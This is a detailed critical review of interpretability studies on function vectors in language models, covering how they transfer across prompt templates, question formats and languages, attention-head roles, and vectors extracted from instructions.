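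### Template style

Each of the four styles has two templates, so every vector has one target template in its own style and six in other styles. Nadaf found no sign that vectors do better in the target that matches their source's style, as they should if they had picked up that style. Average accuracy was 42.4% within a style and 43.8% across styles in base Llama, and 72.3% and 73.5% in instruction-tuned Gemma. The difference was not significant in any model, with p-values from 0.40 to 0.99.

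Nadaf infers that the vectors contain an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style, but his test is too weak to establish this by itself. The published differences and test statistics imply a standard error of 3.4 to 3.9 points in every model, so the test could reliably detect only a style effect of about seven points or more. Most of that uncertainty probably comes from differences between easy and hard tasks. Every task contributes eight pairs within a style and 48 across styles, so comparing the two groups task by task would remove those differences and make the test much more sensitive. Still, the average within a style isn't visibly higher in any of the six models, so a large effect of these four styles is unlikely.

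A more serious problem is that every template specifies its task. Base Llama gets only 8% of capitals right without help, but five examples raise the score to 84%. Llama can therefore recall most of the capitals, and prompts such as `The capital of x is` and `What is the capital of x?` already specify the task. Without examples, it probably fails to give the bare name straight away. After a question, for instance, a base model may write another question. The vector might then need to supply only something like "answer now, in one word", because the template supplies the rest. Such a vector would transfer well between all four styles without containing anything about capitals.

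Nadaf's subtraction makes this possibility more serious. His prompts without examples also name the task, so subtracting their activations should cancel much of the task information in the wording but not the typical form of an answer. His baselines fit this account too. Across tasks, zero-shot accuracy correlates with accuracy after injection at 0.73 to 0.87 in the six models (1 is a perfect linear relation). Nadaf reads this as evidence that vectors redirect abilities the model already has. That is reasonable, but a vector that only brought out the answer already specified in the prompt would produce the same pattern.

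Injecting vectors from the wrong task would separate the two explanations. If the plural vector improved `antonym(x) =` as much as the antonym vector does, a vector would not need to carry the antonym task to score well there. Nadaf's 4,032 pairs can't test this, because each pair stays within one task. The 20 neutral templates that Todd and colleagues used are a stricter test of whether a vector carries its task, and with them the effect on zero-shot queries fell by about a third.

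### Strong and weak source templates

Some templates supply much better vectors than others. The accuracy of antonym vectors in their own templates ranges from 10% to 92%, as the first table shows. For plurals, six of the eight vectors reach 100% in base Llama, but the one from `x in plural form is` reaches only 16%. A vector's accuracy in its own template correlates with its accuracy in the other seven, from 0.80 in base Mistral to 0.93 in base Gemma. Nadaf concludes that transfer fails mainly because the source vector is weak, not because the two templates are mismatched, and explains the drop in Spanish the same way.

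Differences in source quality can't explain why the Spanish vectors' average accuracy fell from 83.3% on their own templates to 65.6% on other templates, though they may well explain why one vector beats another. If accuracy depended only on how good the source was and how hard the target was, with the two effects simply added together, the two averages would be identical however weak some sources were, because each template counts equally in both averages, as a source and as a target. The drop therefore comes from a mismatch between templates.

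The correlations are also less informative than they look. Nadaf gives one per model, apparently calculated over all tasks. Plural vectors tend to do well across templates and synonym vectors poorly, so a high correlation would appear even if the choice of source template made no difference within a task. A separate correlation for each task would be more convincing. It is also unclear which pairs Nadaf included. For four of the six models, the number of pairs listed beside the correlation is the same as the number he gives elsewhere for a different group, pairs whose vectors are similar but transfer badly.

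### Cosine similarity and the effect of pooling

In a smaller study, Nadaf had found that vectors pointing in more similar directions seemed to transfer worse between templates, although one might expect the opposite. Across three tasks in one eight-billion-parameter base model, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572.

That result came from pooling different tasks. Suppose, for example, that two tasks fail in every template and their vectors have cosine similarities around 0.9, while a third task's vectors work 70% of the time and have similarities around 0.6. Even if similarity is unrelated to accuracy within each task, high similarity goes with failure in the pooled data, because the two failing tasks happen to have the more similar vectors. This effect is known as Simpson's paradox. Two of the three tasks in the smaller study had in fact almost never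 worked, even in their own templates.

The strong negative correlation disappears with 12 tasks. Pooled correlations now range from −0.199 in base Mistral to +0.126 in instruction-tuned Gemma, with +0.013 in base Llama. The sign still reverses in instruction-tuned Mistral, where the pooled correlation is −0.187 but the average correlation within a task is +0.139. Nadaf rightly attributes this to the mix of tasks, but his description of the mix can't be right. He says that easy tasks have both high similarity and high accuracy, which would raise the pooled correlation. Backward spelling is a better example, because its vectors are the most similar across templates by his measure but hardly work in most models.

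Nadaf then tested how well the task and cosine similarity predict transfer accuracy. The task alone accounts for 40% to 58% of the variance, depending on the model, and adding cosine similarity accounts for at most 1.1 percentage points more. Based on these figures, a researcher couldn't tell which vectors will transfer by comparing their directions, and would have to inject them and look at the results.

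Nadaf also counts cases in which the two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.80 but the transfer accuracy is below 40%. He reports thousands in every model, including 6,657 in base Llama. Each model has only 672 pairs of templates, so the count must include the same pair more than once, probably because he counts each pair again at every layer he tested. In another analysis he gives the number of pairs as 10,752 to 14,112 per model, which is 672 times 16 and 672 times 21. Testing every second layer, as he did in another experiment, would give those numbers of layers. The p-values also fit this explanation, since a correlation of 0.053 with a p-value of 0.116 for antonyms in base Llama implies roughly 900 observations, and 56 pairs at 16 layers make 896.

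Counting over layers changes what the failures mean. Injection works at some layers and not at others, so a pair that transfers perfectly at its best layer could still add up to 15 failures to the total. The thousands of cases therefore don't show that most similar vectors fail to transfer. (The table with these counts has an error as well. It lists 4,470 highly similar pairs in base Llama, fewer than the 6,657 failures that should be among them.)

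The small contribution of cosine similarity may partly come from the same practice. If the regression also mixes good and bad layers, much of the variation in accuracy comes from the layer, which could hide a relation that holds at the best layers. Similarity may also vary little, because Nadaf's reported failure rate for base Llama implies that over 80% of the entries have a cosine similarity above 0.80. Repeating the regression at a single good layer would better test whether similar vectors transfer well.

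Nadaf also claims that the vectors carry instructions for computing an answer, not the answer itself. He used the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, injection worked but the lens almost never placed the right answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. For capitals in base Llama, the best template reached 88% with the vector, while the lens found the answer in 5.6% of cases. But Nadaf took those lens readings from runs without the vector, where Llama seldom gives the capital anyway, so the gap is less surprising than it sounds. He also applied the lens after injection and still found the capital at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, however, the lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next token. If his readings include that layer, then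 either the model writes something else before the capital when it answers correctly, or Nadaf checked for the wrong form of the word. A small neural network that he trained to read the answers found them in five of the ten cases. The result fits the idea that vectors carry instructions, but it doesn't exclude the simpler possibility that they mainly make the model output an answer already present in its activations.

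### Vectors that work for the wrong reason

Accuracy can also be misleading, as it was in the month-shift experiment, where the vectors made the model name a neighbouring month instead of moving forward by k months. Function vectors were extracted for each value of k from 0 to 11, using six different sets of months in the examples. The template and the number of examples stayed the same.

The score is a margin, calculated as the share of right answers minus the share of answers that name a month next to the one in the query. A margin of +1 means the vector always performs the shift, and −1 means the model always names a neighbour of the query month. The average leaves out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the right answer is the query month or one of its neighbours.

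| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

When the prompt contains fewer different months, the extracted vectors produce the intended shift less often and a neighbouring month more often. Yet the model's few-shot accuracy is higher on every restricted set than on the full one, even for months that never appear in the examples. So the model could work out the shift from those prompts, but the vectors extracted from them didn't reproduce it. Choosing prompts by few-shot accuracy alone would have favoured the ones that gave the wrong vector.

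The usual injection test did not reveal the problem because it averages over all shifts. Without a vector, the model repeats the query month, which is right only for a shift of 0 and so gives 8% overall. The September-to-December vectors raised this to 26%, about what a model would score if it got the three easy shifts right and failed the other nine. The experimenters tried 672 combinations of layer, strength and other settings for the faulty vectors, and none gave a positive margin. Hendel's replacement method also gave a negative margin, even for the full set of months.

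The experiment covers one small model and one family of tasks, and it never changes the template. But a test that did change the template would have the same problem. If a vector encodes the wrong task, injecting it into a second template may raise accuracy there too, and the result will look like successful transfer.

Most of Nadaf's tasks are less exposed to this fault because he draws the examples from lists of 60 to 95 different pairs. His colour task is more exposed because about eight colours cover all the answers. A vector that only made common colours more likely could score a fair number of hits in any template, whatever the object. The colour vectors transfer without loss in base Llama, which is consistent with this explanation. Listing the wrong colours the model gives would help to test it. If the vector carries the real task, the errors should at least be plausible for the object,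 whereas a general preference for common colours would lead the model to answer "red" as readily for a banana as for a brick.

### Attention heads whose effect changes with the task

The vectors in the month-shift experiment went wrong because of the examples. A function vector could also fail in a new setting because the attention heads behind it have a different effect there. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some of the heads behind function vectors, which it calls writers, support the right answer, while others, which it calls cancellers, oppose it.

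The main experiments use three small models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts contain pairs of numbers labeled A or B, as in `3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,`. Here A means the sum is above 7, so the next label should be A. One family of rules compares numbers like this, and the other tests whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang measured how each head's output changes the balance between the two labels, then set the outputs of each group of heads to zero.

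Removing the writers cut the odds of the right label by 22% to 63%, depending on the model and the rules, while removing the cancellers raised the odds by 14% to 34%. Removing both groups changed the odds less than removing the writers alone, which Wang treats as the main evidence for two opposing groups. This result adds less to the separate removals than Wang implies, because the two opposite effects roughly add together. In the published results, the combined effect is always within 0.09 of their sum on Wang's logarithmic scale. The attention patterns are better evidence for two groups. Writers direct 34% to 52% of their attention to the labels in the examples, while cancellers attend less to the labels and more to the punctuation between them.

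The negative effect of most cancellers probably comes from the content of the examples rather than from the template, even though these heads attend partly to punctuation. Wang traced the effect to the content in 20 of 27 cases.

The heads' roles carried over well when only the rule changed. Wang took the groups of heads found with one family of rules and removed them while the model worked on the other family. In all three models and in both directions, the writers still helped and the cancellers still hurt. The prompts kept the same format and two labels, so this tests transfer between tasks rather than templates.

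The roles were less stable on antonyms and capitals, which Wang tested in the smallest model with prompts of the form `word: answer`. Wang counts three of the four transfers as successful, though in one of them removing the cancellers raised the answer's score by only 0.03 nats (natural-log units). In the fourth, from the comparison rules to antonyms, the cancellers had the opposite effect, and removing them lowered the right antonym's score by 1.56 nats, a larger change than any in the number tasks.

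The strongest canceller in the smallest model shows the pattern in a single head. It opposes the right label under both kinds of rules. On antonyms it helps slightly, since removing it makes the result 0.069 nats worse, and on capitals it has no measurable effect. Wang suggests that the head suppresses whatever the examples have already shown. This can hurt the right label in the number tasks, where it has usually appeared before, and help the right antonym, which is normally a new word. But the right capital is normally new too, so the suggestion doesn't explain why the head has no measurable effect on capitals. The head's effect on antonyms is also tiny compared with the reversal of the whole group, so most of that reversal must come from elsewhere.

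Moving from number pairs to antonyms changes the template, the task and the kind of answer at once, so this result doesn't show that a new template alone can reverse a head's role. Isolating the template would require comparing the same heads on the antonym task in two formats, such as `word: answer` and a question-and-answer prompt.

Wang also concludes that the usual method for finding function vectors ranks heads by the size of their effect and so mixes the two groups unnoticed. In the number tasks, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each setting included 64% of the cancellers and 4% of the writers for the comparison rules, and 8% of the cancellers and 59% of the writers for the divisibility rules. The method of Todd and colleagues differs slightly from the one Wang describes, because their score is signed and they choose the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer.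 A canceller could still be chosen if it raised that probability through later heads more than it lowered it directly, but Wang's ranking doesn't measure how often that happens.

Leaving out the cancellers hasn't produced a better vector so far. When Wang injected vectors made only from writers, they boosted the right label more than vectors from the full set of heads did, but Wang couldn't establish any improvement in accuracy. Using only the writers also gave no advantage when the heads' outputs were replaced with their averages, a method that doesn't require choosing an injection strength.

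## Vectors compared across question types and languages

Nadaf found no sign that vectors work better on templates in the style they were extracted from, but all his templates for a task required the same word as the answer. Opiełka and colleagues compared three formats in which the right answer could be an English word, a French word or the letter of a multiple-choice option. They found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between question types.

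Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested two Llama models on three relations between words and on the ideas of "previous" and "next". For the ICLR 2026 version, Opiełka and colleagues extended the tests to four models and seven relations, and one important result changed.

### One relation in three formats

The seven relations are antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation is tested in three formats, with 50 prompts per combination, for a total of 1,050 prompts. The models are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

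The table shows antonyms in each format. The French pair comes from the conference poster by Opiełka and colleagues, which shows the pairs with arrows.

| Format | One of the examples | Final query | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | `Q: resistant A: susceptible` | `Q: hairy A:` | An English antonym |
| Open-ended French | `heureux → triste` | `grande →` | A French antonym |
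| Multiple choice | `Q: unveil A: ? (a) optional (b) mild (c) con (d) conceal Response: (d)` | `Q: minute A: ? (a) conservative (b) hour (c) retail (d) awake Response: (` | The letter b |

Multiple-choice prompts are longer, so they contain only three examples, while open-ended prompts contain five. The two question types therefore differ slightly in how much information they give about the task, as well as in format.

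### Representational similarity analysis

Patching finds attention heads that affect the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also wanted to find heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format, whether or not those heads affect the answer. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, which they applied to each head separately:

1. Run all the prompts and record the head's output at the last token of each.
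2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts. These numbers form the similarity matrix $S$.
3. Make a second matrix of the same size, the design matrix $D$. Enter 1 for a pair of prompts that show the same relation, whatever their formats, and 0 for any other pair.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two matrices, using each pair once:

$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho(S_{\ell j}, D)$$

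A rank correlation ignores the exact similarities and uses only their order. The score is high if the pairs that share a relation are also the pairs with the most similar outputs. Here is an invented example with two heads and four prompts, which make six pairs:

| Pair of prompts | Entry in $D$ | Similarity, head A | Similarity, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
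| Plural open, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural open | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **Score** | | **0.83** | **0** |

Head A's outputs are most similar for prompts that share a relation, so it scores 0.83, the highest score possible with these six pairs. Head B scores zero because its outputs depend mainly on the question type.

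The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It differs from a function vector only in which heads are summed. To choose the heads for function vectors, Opiełka and colleagues use the patching method of Todd and colleagues, but average each head's causal effect over all three formats instead of using English questions alone.

The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs, about 14% of which share a relation. A head that separated the relations perfectly would score about 0.60, because a ranking can't fully match a matrix of zeros and ones. About a third of the pairs that share a relation also share a format, so a head can get part of its score without being invariant to format. Excluding those pairs would make the test stricter.

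The method doesn't find suitable heads for every relation. In the preprint, the best head for relations between words scored 0.75, where perfect separation would give about 0.82. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 98% of items such as Monday → Tuesday correctly. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model has no general representation of these ideas, or at least none that a linear method can detect. But their versions of "next" were hardly the same task in different formats, since one required the next item in a familiar list and another required the word or letter that follows an asterisk in a jumbled sequence.

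### Which vectors are alike

In the larger Llama, function vectors cluster by question type. Vectors in the same cluster have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though their prompts cover different relations. The antonym vector from multiple choice is therefore much closer to the plural vector from multiple choice than to the antonym vector from open questions. Concept vectors mostly cluster by relation but still vary somewhat with question type, and their average similarity in the corresponding clusters is 0.55.

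Language makes much less difference than question type. In the preprint's similarity matrices, function vectors for English and French antonyms fall into the same cluster, while the multiple-choice vectors are separate. The preprint's concept vectors have an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between question types. The later paper's format score also distinguishes only open questions from multiple choice, so the finding that function vectors cluster by format is about question type.

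The finding about concept vectors follows partly from the method. Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads because their outputs cluster by relation, and then showed, apparently with the same prompts, that the sum of those outputs clusters by relation. A fairer test would choose the heads using some relations and measure clustering on others. This problem doesn't affect the result for function vectors, because they chose those heads by causal effect.

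The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors have none in common in any of the four models. The last column below gives the average overlap between two random sets of 100 heads, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
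| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Chance would also give zero overlap among five heads, so this result doesn't show that the two kinds of head overlap less than chance. In the top 100, they coincide about three times as often as random sets would in three of the models, and more than six times as often in the larger Qwen. Only a few heads have a measurable causal effect, though, so the lower causal ranks mean little. The table does show that the heads with the strongest effect on the answer are not the ones that represent the relation most consistently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found another set of heads that represent tasks, called lexical task heads, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. These also overlap little with the top 20 function-vector heads, so models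 may well represent a task in several places at once.

### Patching from one format into another

The choice of heads could depend on format. Ordinary patching takes a head's output from a prompt in the same format as the prompt that receives it, which might favour format-specific heads. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues used the larger Llama and patched outputs from correct prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. The effect is the average rise in the probability of the right answer, shown here for the head with the largest rise.

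| Outputs from | Patched into | Largest effect | Usual function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Every row contains function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads. This resolves the concern about head selection for the first four rows. The last two rows provide little evidence, because when no head has much effect, the order of the top five is mostly noise.

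The second row is surprising because patching in a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right English word by 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from the two question types are nearly perpendicular. Opiełka and colleagues infer from the low similarity that function vectors for a relation have no common direction that a linear method could find. That inference is too strong, since a large format component can hide a smaller shared one. The patching result suggests that a shared component exists, but patching also removes a misleading output from the corrupted prompt, which might help by itself. Patching in multiple-choice outputs for the wrong relation would show how much of the 23-point gain depends on the specific relation, such as antonym or plural.

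### A prompt that mixes two tasks

In the steering test, each prompt shows three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, and ends with a new word. In the poster's version, the pairs are rich:poor, pretty:ugly, funny:boring, fast:rapide and strong:fort, followed by "start". Without a vector, models tend to translate the new word. Opiełka and colleagues add a whole vector for the first relation at the last token and measure how much this raises the probability of that relation's answer, here "end".

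The next table shows the percentage points gained after injection for the word "salty" in the larger Llama. Before injection, the model gives a probability of 49% to the first piece of the French translation and 2% to "sweet".

| Antonym vector from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
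| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. "Frais" and "fade" are French for fresh and bland. All three concept vectors make the model favour "sweet", but among the function vectors only the English one does.

The same pattern appears less clearly across the other relations and models. Function vectors extracted from English prompts give the largest gains, but those extracted from French prompts, and especially from multiple-choice prompts, are often much less effective. Concept vectors give smaller gains but lose less of their effect when the question type or language changes.

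The vector in the last row promotes an opening bracket and barely raises "A", even though the paper's sample multiple-choice prompt already ends with that bracket and the next token should be a letter. Perhaps the prompts used to extract the vector stopped one token earlier than the sample. If so, the bracket would be the right next token in every multiple-choice prompt, whatever the relation or correct option, which matters for interpreting the vector.

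To measure consistency over the whole distribution, Opiełka and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the model's next-token probabilities after injection of a French or multiple-choice vector, $p$, with those after injection of the English vector, $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two vectors lead to identical predictions, and grows as the predictions become less alike. Suppose that with the English vector, the model gives "sweet" a probability of 60% and everything else 40%. If the probabilities with the other vector are 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.02. If they are 1% and 99%, it is 0.86. Concept vectors had the lower divergence in all four models, and their advantage was greater for multiple choice than for French.

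This measure favours weak vectors. A vector that did nothing would get a perfect score of zero, because the predictions would be the same whichever format it was extracted from. Concept vectors have smaller effects, so some of their advantage is suspect. It can't all come from weakness, because in the "salty" example they move "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. Comparing the two kinds of vector at strengths that give equal gains from English prompts would remove the bias.

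The choice of strength may also have favoured concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the strength on antonym prompts, and they list one setting for each model, apparently for both kinds of vector, with a strength of 10 or 15. In the preprint, function vectors worked best at a strength of 1 and concept vectors at 10. A strength of 10 could exaggerate whatever format information a function vector contains. However, the preprint's function vectors had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts, even at a strength of 1, so lowering the strength might not make them work.

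In the preprint, concept vectors also performed little better than the baseline when they were extracted from multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues then suggested that a similarity of 0.8 was enough for a vector to transfer but 0.7 was not. The later paper reports that concept vectors do transfer from multiple choice. Its experiments used more relations to choose the heads, different numbers of heads and a different mix of examples, and the papers don't show which change was responsible. The evidence that concept vectors transfer from multiple choice is therefore newer and less settled than the evidence for French.

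The concept vectors' success also has a simpler possible explanation. The competing task is always translation into French, so a vector that only suppressed French would make an English antonym more likely without containing anything about antonyms. A variant of the test makes this less plausible. Its Spanish prompts mix antonyms with translation into English, and the concept vector comes from English antonyms. After "vivo" (alive), the vector steers the model towards "muerto" (dead) rather than an English word. A general preference for English can't explain that, but a vector that suppressed all translation still could. Injecting the plural concept vector into an antonym prompt would be a useful control. If it made the antonym as likely as the antonym vector does, the effect would not be specific to the antonym concept.

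### Starting a task and strengthening one

Concept vectors do poorly on zero-shot queries, the test that first made task vectors interesting. In the preprint, function vectors reached about 50% accuracy in the smaller Llama and 58% in the larger one, while concept vectors reached 14% and 2%. The later paper also found that concept vectors had very little effect on zero-shot queries.

Opiełka and colleagues explain this by distinguishing starting a task from strengthening one that is already present. A function vector can start a task in a prompt that gives no sign of it. A concept vector can only strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, as the mixed prompts do with their three antonym examples. This would also explain why the English concept vector leads to a Spanish antonym in a Spanish prompt. The vector strengthens "give the opposite", and the examples determine the language.

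Alternatively, concept vectors may contain the task but lack the format information that a zero-shot query also needs. The preprint suggests this when it states that function vectors include lower-level details necessary for the right output. Shuffled-label prompts could distinguish the two explanations, because they show the format without the task. If a concept vector worked on these prompts, that would indicate that zero-shot queries fail for lack of format information. The patching results are evidence against this explanation, since the corrupted prompts also keep the format and restoring a concept-vector head hardly helps. But patching restores one head at a time, and adding the sum of several heads' outputs at ten times the strength might have a larger effect.

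How the two kinds of head work together is also unknown. Opiełka and colleagues hypothesize that the concept-vector heads may either detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which then carry it out, or form a backup circuit that normally has little influence. The two kinds of head lie in similar layers, which fits poorly with a strict sequence from detection to execution but doesn't rule it out. Switching off the concept-vector heads and checking whether function vectors still form would be a direct test.

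### Whether multiple choice is still the same task

The objection to the multiple-choice results is that they may reflect a change of task rather than format. The model has to compare four options, choose one and write its letter instead of producing an antonym. This is a different function from inputs to outputs, so a vector that represents the function correctly should be different too.

Independent studies have also found evidence that models do extra work in multiple choice. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes earlier research on "correct letter heads", which attend to the option labels and promote the right one. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs of two separate stages in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear classifiers to predict the model's answer from the residual stream at different tokens, then shuffled the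 letters while leaving the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the classifiers could predict the position of the model's chosen option but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they could predict the letter but no longer the position.

Wong and colleagues studied two fairly small models with one prompt layout, but their result suggests why patching into multiple choice had so little effect. Opiełka and colleagues patch at the last token. If the model has largely settled on an option by then, information about antonyms arrives too late, and what the last token needs is a letter. (If the expected token was really the opening bracket, there is a duller explanation, since the corrupted prompts would have produced a bracket anyway.)

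The objection is stronger than Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge, because their three wrong options are answers to other, randomly chosen items. For "unveil", the options are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the model can find the answer, "conceal", by picking the word most closely related to "unveil", without identifying the task as antonyms. The same shortcut works for "minute" and "hour", which are hardly antonyms, and it would work for categories, plurals and most of the other relations. If the model uses it, all seven relations become nearly the same task in multiple choice, and their function vectors should look alike, as they do. Wrong options that are related to the query in other ways would block the shortcut. For "big", these could be "large", "bigger" and "size", with "small" as the answer.

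In one of two checks, Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters, so the model had to answer with the option's text. The function vectors from these prompts still clustered with the other multiple-choice vectors, so the letters don't cause the split. But the model still had to pick a word from a list, and the shortcut still worked.

In their second check, Opiełka and colleagues examined individual heads in the larger Llama. Three heads were among the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten for multiple choice only. If the multiple-choice heads handled choosing an option and the three common heads handled the relation, the common heads should give similar outputs for antonyms in both question types, but their outputs were nearly perpendicular. Within multiple choice, these heads' outputs did cluster by relation to some extent, so the model isn't relying on the shortcut alone.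 The check rules out a clean split of the two functions between separate heads, but one head's output could still contain both the relation and the demands of multiple choice, as Opiełka and colleagues accept.

A better experiment would change the layout without changing the function. For example, the prompt could list four options and ask for an antonym that is not among them. It would look like multiple choice, but the model would have to produce a word, as in an open-ended question. If the function vectors still formed a separate cluster from the open-ended ones, the layout would be responsible. If they joined the open-ended cluster, the original split would reflect the change of task.

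### What the French prompts add

Most of this objection doesn't apply to French prompts, because the model must produce the antonym itself instead of comparing options and matching one to a letter. The input and output words change, so the function isn't strictly identical, but each output is still the antonym of its input.

Function vectors do much better here than the steering scores suggest. In the "salty" example, the French antonym vector still led to antonyms, but in French. The French words for "sweet", "fresh" and "bland" gained 71 points in total, if "ins" (+3) is the start of "insipide". With the English vector, "sweet", "fresh" and "bland" gained 78 points. Only English antonyms count as correct in this test, so the French ones are scored as failures. Counting antonyms in either language would show that most of the effect survived and that the vector also set the output language.

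The mixed prompt may contribute to the choice of French, because it already contains two translations into French. This would explain why vectors from Spanish prompts, which one would expect to favour Spanish, raised the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain a general signal for translation or a foreign language, and that the prompt then determines which language. They saw the effect in the two larger models, but it was negligible in the smaller ones, and concept vectors showed almost none of it in any model.

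Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found that vectors for translation itself are similarly imprecise. They extracted function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish prompts in three models with two to three billion parameters. They injected these vectors into zero-shot queries for 120 English words and tracked the correct translations in ten languages. Each vector moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in languages that never appeared in its prompts, including Russian, Arabic and Hindi. For "password" in Gemma-2-2B, the Italian "parola" gained the most, 11 percentage points, although no vector came from Italian prompts.

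The translation directions also rely on many of the same heads. All the directions compared share eight of their top ten heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in the third model, Tiny Aya. When Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, translations into other languages also dropped in the ranking, while scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two points.

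Laiyk and colleagues warn that a word can climb from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still have no chance of appearing in the model's output. Their study therefore shows that a French vector improves the ranking of correct Hindi words, but not that it makes the model translate into Hindi. It also doesn't explain why Nadaf's Spanish vectors did so poorly in new templates, where a general signal to translate should have been enough.

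## Vectors from demonstrations compared with vectors from instructions

All the task vectors discussed so far came from prompts with worked examples, also called demonstrations. A written instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", names the task but contains no sample answers. If a model formed the same internal representation of a task from both kinds of prompt, the same attention heads should produce it, and it shouldn't matter which kind of prompt a vector came from.

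Two studies seem to conflict on whether demonstrations and instructions rely on the same attention heads. Davidson and colleagues found that they mostly rely on different heads. Yang, Li and colleagues found in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that most of the heads they examined were common to both.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

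To extend the method of Todd and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues needed a supply of instructions and a replacement for shuffled labels, since an instruction has no labels to shuffle.

Davidson and colleagues got the instructions by showing examples of each task to the largest Llama 3.1 model and asking it to write prompts that would help a smaller model. It wrote short prompts of up to ten words and longer ones. Some described the wrong task. For example, the instructions for picking the one abstract concept from a list of objects included requests for an adverb or a verb. For each tested model and task, the researchers kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy, which should have removed most of the bad ones.

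Each instruction prompt consists of an instruction followed by a query, such as `Q: Egypt A:`. The demonstration prompts end with a query in the same format, so both types of prompt have the same last token, a colon. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one between open questions and multiple choice, where the correct answer also changes.

Davidson and colleagues then score the heads by causal indirect effect, as in the original method, but replace the instruction with uninformative text instead of shuffling labels.

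They use three kinds of uninformative text, each about as long and as probable under the model as the real instruction. The examples replace the instruction "Create an opposing term".

| Uninformative text | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, each about as likely in its place as the token it replaces | `cabbage(path_info ===` |
| The beginning of a passage from Wikipedia | `The adult cattle egret` |
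| An instruction for another task | `Provide the plural version` |

The function vector comes from the 20 heads with the highest average scores across tasks, text types and instruction lengths. Davidson and colleagues applied the method to 50 tasks, nearly all from the collection that Todd and colleagues used, in 12 models with one to eight billion parameters. They left out six classification tasks because the generated instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer.

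These texts are not equivalent to shuffled labels. A prompt with shuffled labels still shows the model that there is a task and that the answers are single words, whereas a sentence about cattle egrets shows neither. With that sentence as the baseline, a head could score well just by conveying that a short answer is wanted. Instructions for other tasks are closer to shuffled labels. Davidson and colleagues found that this baseline selected somewhat different heads from the other two, although they describe the differences as small. Using only this baseline would have made the comparison with demonstrations fairer.

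### How well instruction vectors work

In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The next table gives accuracy without any vector, averaged over the tasks, for some of the models.

| Model | Query alone | Five best instructions | Shuffled labels | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 15% | 71% | 15% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 11% | 83% | 19% | 79% |
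| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13% | 77% | 20% | 82% |
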